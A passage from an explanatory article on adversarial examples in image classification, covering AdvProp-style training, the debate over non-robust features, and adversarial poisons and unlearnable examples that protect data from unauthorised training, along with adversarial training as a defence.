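| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5% | 56.4 |

One attack step gave higher clean accuracy than five and took less than half the compute. The shortened run did badly because it made only 15 passes through the data instead of 105. Fast AdvProp attacks a fifth of the images and reuses the attack's gradients to update the weights. Its 0.3-point gain in accuracy could be partly chance, and there was no gain on a ResNet-101. Attacking half of the images with the same total compute lowered accuracy to 75.4%. The reduction in corruption error is more convincing, since it appeared on all three ResNets that Mei and colleagues tested.

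Ordinary augmentation is the better first choice for a developer with a small dataset. It takes few resources, and in the 2025 comparison it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by 5 to 10 points, far more than adversarial examples have added to clean accuracy. For small ImageNet networks, Xie and colleagues found that AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image transformations, did slightly better than AdvProp. On the larger B7 network, AutoAugment added 0.5 points, AdvProp 0.9 and the two together 1.2, so adversarial examples are most worthwhile for a large network that already uses good augmentation.

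In that case, a weak attack, separate normalisation layers and a majority of clean images are sensible defaults. Vision transformers can benefit too. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) shares perturbations across images instead of computing one for each. Its clean-accuracy gains are similar to those of the per-image method, and training is up to 70% faster.

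## What does a model learn from a fixed set of targeted examples?

A new model can learn a lot from a fixed set of adversarial images if they are labeled with the classes the attacked model assigns them, but almost nothing useful if they keep their original labels. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of label on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They trained a source model normally, attacked it once on every training image, and then trained a new model on the altered images alone. With the original labels, the new model classified 6.25% of clean test images correctly, which is worse than guessing. With the source model's labels for the altered images, it classified 75.69% correctly.

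### Images labelled with their target class

The idea of changing the labels comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They built their training sets as follows:

1. They trained a source model on the original images and labels.
2. They gave each image a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every class to the next one in the list. Under the fixed rule, every cat gets the target "deer" and every deer gets the target "dog".
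3. They used PGD to push each image towards its target. On CIFAR-10 the L2 budget was 0.5, which is about two brightness levels out of 255 per colour value if the change is spread evenly.
4. They labelled each altered image with its target and trained a new model from scratch on the result.

These training sets look mislabelled to a person. Under the fixed rule, every picture of a cat has the label "deer". With random targets, about one label in ten is right by chance. The table gives the new models' accuracy on clean test images with correct labels. Restricted ImageNet sorts some ImageNet classes into nine groups, such as "dog" and "bird".

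| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets as labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets as labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues explain this with what they call non-robust features. In a problem with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it agrees with the class on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget:

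$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Bigr] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. The weak features in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues are an example.

On this account, altering a picture of a cat to make a model classify it as "deer" adds real features of deer, too faint for people to notice. A new model trained on the altered pictures learns to associate these features with the label "deer". Since ordinary photographs of deer have the same features, the new model classifies many of them correctly.

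### Why fixed targets are the harder test

With random targets, the new model might be learning from robust features instead. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Under random labels, the feature averages 0 for images labelled "cat" and for those labelled "dog". After the attack, the averages are +0.1 and −0.1. A model could learn from this small difference that high values mean "cat", which is also true of clean images.

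With fixed targets, every image labelled "cat" in this example is a dog. The attack raises the feature only from −1 to −0.9, so a model that relies on it learns that low values mean "cat" and misclassifies clean images. Robust features therefore lower the test accuracy, and the model's correct predictions must come from something else. This makes the 43.7% test accuracy better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%.

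In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier using only ten robust features. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 23.5% after training on the random-target set and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target set. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so robust features may explain a larger share of the random-target result than Goh suggests.

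Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the fixed-target experiment with an adversarially trained source model. A small perturbation rarely changes such a model's prediction, so the altered images should contain few non-robust features of the target. The new model's accuracy on clean images was 5.8%. Its accuracy rose to 65.5% when they shifted the test labels by the same rule, so that "deer" counted as the right answer for a cat. The model had learned to match the visible content of the pictures to the wrong labels. With an ordinary source model, the two figures were 43.7% and 16.2%.

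### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made targeted examples that contain no such features. For an image $x$ with true class $y$ and target $t$, the attack minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $f$ is the source model and $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ are ten other networks trained on the same data. The source model has to predict the target while the other ten still predict the true class. A perturbation that added general features of the target would fool the ten as well, so the attack has to exploit peculiarities of the source model.

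Nakkiran then trained new models on these images under the fixed rule. "Transfer" is the share of examples that a separately trained network assigned to the target.

| Attack | Budget | Transfer | Clean test, correct labels | Clean test, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | L-infinity, 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD | L2, 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
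| Nakkiran's | L2, 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both attacks fooled the source model more than 98% of the time, but the new model learned about the correct classes only from the PGD examples. Nakkiran concludes that some adversarial examples are features and others are bugs, depending on how one finds them. The contrast between the attacks may be slightly exaggerated, because the second term of the loss can also strengthen features of the original class and so reinforce the wrong labels.

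With PGD and the L-infinity budget, the new model followed the visible content more often than the perturbations (40.4% compared with 23.7%). Non-robust features were still enough to beat chance, but they didn't dominate as they had in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment.

Nakkiran's second example uses data with no non-robust features, by any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 that had fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

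Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to say that all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, removing bugs such as overfitting won't get rid of adversarial examples. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for a link between how well adversarial examples transfer and how much networks can learn from them. In their own experiment, they trained five network designs on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Nakkiran's examples fit this trend, since they hardly transfer and networks learn nothing from them. Adversarial examples would then transfer because different networks learn similar non-robust features from similar data.

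### Does the new model just copy the old one's errors?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that the perturbations aren't necessary. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and used it to label the 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabeled, unperturbed and with the model's wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on these alone reached 49.7% test accuracy.

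In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these labelled pictures recognised 91.04% of real digits. Wallace regards all of these results as distillation, because the wrong labels contain information about the model that produced them and the new model recovers part of it.

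Engstrom and colleagues argue that the new model can't be copying the old one's weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different designs. They hypothesize that it copies the old model's features instead. If the half-trained network has learned that frogs often appear on green backgrounds, it will label a horse on grass "frog". The new network will then learn to link green with "frog", which is often correct.

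Their best argument relies on Nakkiran's images. These are also labelled with the source model's errors, yet a model trained on them learns almost nothing about the correct classes. Learning those classes must therefore also depend on which features accompany the errors. Fowl and colleagues add a similar control. They had a CIFAR-10 network label photographs of house numbers and trained a new network on the result, which was far less accurate than one trained on adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Wallace's experiment does show that a model can learn from wrong labels without perturbations. But a half-trained network probably confuses mostly classes that look alike, so its labels partly fit the visible content, whereas a fixed rule that labels every cat a "deer" ignores resemblance.

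A model that is already trained loses little accuracy from such data. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network kept nearly all of its accuracy after further training only on its own adversarial examples, labeled with its wrong predictions. Other choices of images or labels lowered its accuracy. The small loss is less surprising than the result for new models, because the labels match what the network already predicts and training has little to correct.

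### What the theory covers

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that learning from perturbations works for a simple network with one hidden layer and two classes, provided that the training images are nearly at right angles to one another. The class that the source model gives to an image $z$ then depends only on the sign of

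$$g(z) = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z \rangle,$$

where $x_n$ are the training images, $y_n = \pm 1$ their labels, $\lambda_n$ positive weights, and $\langle x_n, z \rangle$ measures how similar $z$ is to $x_n$. The strongest attack on this rule adds the same pattern to every image with target +1 and subtracts it from every image with target −1. The pattern is a weighted sum of all the training images, so it contains information about both classes even if it looks like noise.

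A new model trained on the altered images, with target labels $t_n$ and its own weights $\lambda'_n$, decides by the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n \langle x_n, z \rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\frac{g(z)}{\bigl\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\bigr\|}.$$

The left term comes from the mislabelled images and the right term from the perturbations. The right term always has the same sign as $g(z)$, so it pushes the prediction towards the source model's answer. If the targets are random, the contributions to the left term largely cancel. For a test image that slightly resembles many training images, the right term outgrows the left by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training images, so using 100 times as many images makes the right term about ten times larger relative to the left.

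If every label is flipped, the left term doesn't cancel, and Kumano and colleagues must also assume that ordinary models rely mainly on non-robust features. The theory is therefore weakest for fixed targets, where the experimental evidence is most convincing. It also requires the budget to shrink as the number of images grows, which doesn't happen in practice. In a second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano and colleagues prove a similar result for wide two-layer networks and any data distribution.

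In their own CIFAR-10 experiments under the L2 norm, accuracy was 77.1% with random targets and 42.8% with fixed ones, in line with the 2019 results. A new model learned something even from perturbations of a few pixels, reaching 54.9% with random targets and 16.8% with fixed ones. When they added perturbations to pure noise instead of real images, the trained models classified about 30% of real MNIST digits correctly but did no better than chance on CIFAR-10.

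### The same images with their original labels

Nakkiran noticed in 2019 that the fixed-target experiment implies a way to sabotage training. A model trained on images of cats that contain faint deer features and have the label "deer" learns that deer features mean "deer". If we rename the labels before training so that each altered image gets its original class back, the model learns instead that deer features mean "cat", and it will label clean photographs of deer "cat". From the 43.7% accuracy in the original experiment, Nakkiran inferred that an attacker could make a model give the shifted label that often without changing any training labels.

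Fowl and colleagues tested this two years later, apparently with larger perturbations, and found a greater effect. They assumed that a data owner, such as a social media company, alters all its images before publishing them so that anyone who trains on them gets a useless model. Researchers call such altered data poisons. The owner makes them with 250 steps of PGD on a source model trained on clean images. The untargeted version raises the loss of the correct class. The targeted version lowers the loss of a target class chosen in advance for each original class, so all hen images, for instance, might have the target "ostrich". The table gives the accuracy of new ResNet-18 networks on clean images.

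| Attack | Budget | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted | 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Targeted | 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Untargeted | 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Targeted | 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

Training on CIFAR-10 images with random noise of up to 8/255 still gave an accuracy of 90.52%, so the direction of the adversarial perturbations causes the drop in accuracy. A ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the clean versions of the same images. A network trained on dogs that the attack had pushed towards "cat" classified clean cats as dogs, as expected from Nakkiran's argument. This systematic confusion is also why accuracy can fall below the 10% that guessing would give.

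Targeted poisons did far more harm than untargeted ones on ImageNet, and more harm on CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the two were about equally harmful. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks on ImageNet push images into relatively few of the 1,000 classes. If an attack pushes 50 breeds of dog towards the same class, the added features can't help a network tell the breeds apart, so it has to use the images' real content. When each class has its own target, the added features identify the label exactly. They didn't test this hypothesis separately, but it fits the smaller difference on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

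By the same reasoning, choosing a random target for each image should make a poor poison when the images keep their original labels, because the added features would carry almost no information about those labels and so would not mislead the model. When the images were labeled with their targets instead, random targets made learning easier because they kept the visible content from misleading the model.

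### Unlearnable examples

Poisons like these are among the methods meant to protect data from unauthorised training. The altered images are often called unlearnable examples. Huang and colleagues' 2021 method, which made the name popular, does the reverse of an adversarial attack. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026), the owner alters each image to bring its training loss close to zero, so that a model has nothing left to learn from it.

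Raising the loss and lowering it can have the same effect because both can add a pattern that predicts the label. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that for several of these methods, the altered images are linearly separable, so a weighted sum of the pixel values is enough to tell the classes apart. A network that uses such a simple rule can fit the training labels without learning what a cat looks like. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses only linear classifiers to make unlearnable data.

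In Fowl and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, models trained on data poisoned with Huang's method reached 19.85% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for adversarial poisons. Adversarial poisons are still competitive, since *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports that its new method does only slightly better under ordinary training. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports that its method holds accuracy to 12.34% on CIFAR-10 and 9.92% on Tiny ImageNet.

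These figures assume that the owner has altered the whole training set. When a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, a model trained on only those images reached 82.30% accuracy, and adding Fowl and colleagues' poisons raised it to 85.34%. When half were clean, adding the poisons lowered accuracy from 92.48% to 92.20%, so the altered images were of no use to the trainer but did little harm. Partial protection works better when the owner can alter every image of a class. In a face recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the pictures of the people they wanted to protect, and accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%.

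Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to make altered images harmful even when they are mixed with clean ones. The Bayes error is the error that even the best possible classifier makes because the classes overlap. If the most likely class has a probability of 80% for every image, the Bayes error is 20%. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from how similar each image is to images of other classes, and alter the images within the budget to increase the estimate. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on only the clean half of the data reached 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half, altered by an older method, raised accuracy to 92.51%, while altering that half with the new method lowered accuracy to 69.68%.

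That is a real improvement, though a trainer who could recognise and discard the altered half would be back at 91.16%. "Provably" is also too strong. The aim is to make models fail on clean images, but the proof shows that the estimated Bayes error of the altered images won't fall, which limits only how well a model can classify altered images.

### Why regenerated examples don't have this effect

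Adversarial training also uses altered images with their correct labels, but it makes new ones against the current model at every step. Suppose a network starts to treat faint cat features as a sign of "dog". In a poisoned dataset, this works for every dog on every pass through the data, so training strengthens the link. In adversarial training, the next attack looks for whatever makes the current network least likely to answer "dog", and it will remove the faint cat features or add them to pictures of other animals. Relying on them then raises the loss, and the network has to use features that the attack can't change within the budget. (Label leaking is the exception, because one-step attacks can be so predictable that even regenerated perturbations offer a shortcut.)

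Adversarial training on poisoned data can repair much of the damage. If the data's owner moved each image by at most ε, the clean image lies within ε of the poisoned one, so a network that gives the right answer everywhere within ε of the poisoned image is also right on the clean image.

In practice, adversarial training only partly repairs the damage. It raised accuracy on clean images from about 7% to 83.01% on Fowl and colleagues' targeted poisons for CIFAR-10, compared with 94.56% for ordinary training on clean data. None of the other defences they tried, including added noise, blurring and several kinds of data augmentation, raised accuracy above 25%. They report that adversarial training also works against several earlier methods of altering data, including Huang's.

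Much of the remaining loss comes from adversarial training itself. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* gives the accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after adversarial training with a seven-step PGD attack, on clean data and on the paper's unlearnable data:

| Training budget | Clean data | Unlearnable data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.31% | 78.15% | 10.16 points |
| 4/255 | 86.41% | 83.36% | 3.05 points |
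| 8/255 | 80.59% | 79.25% | 1.34 points |
| 16/255 | 60.15% | 58.23% | 1.92 points |

At 8/255, the altered data lowered accuracy by little more than a point. A trainer who only wants clean accuracy would do better with 4/255, which leaves more of the shortcut in place but gives up less accuracy for robustness. The protection then comes mainly from the extra computation that adversarial training requires and the accuracy it loses. On ImageNet that loss can be large. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on clean images fell from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training, even without poisoned data.
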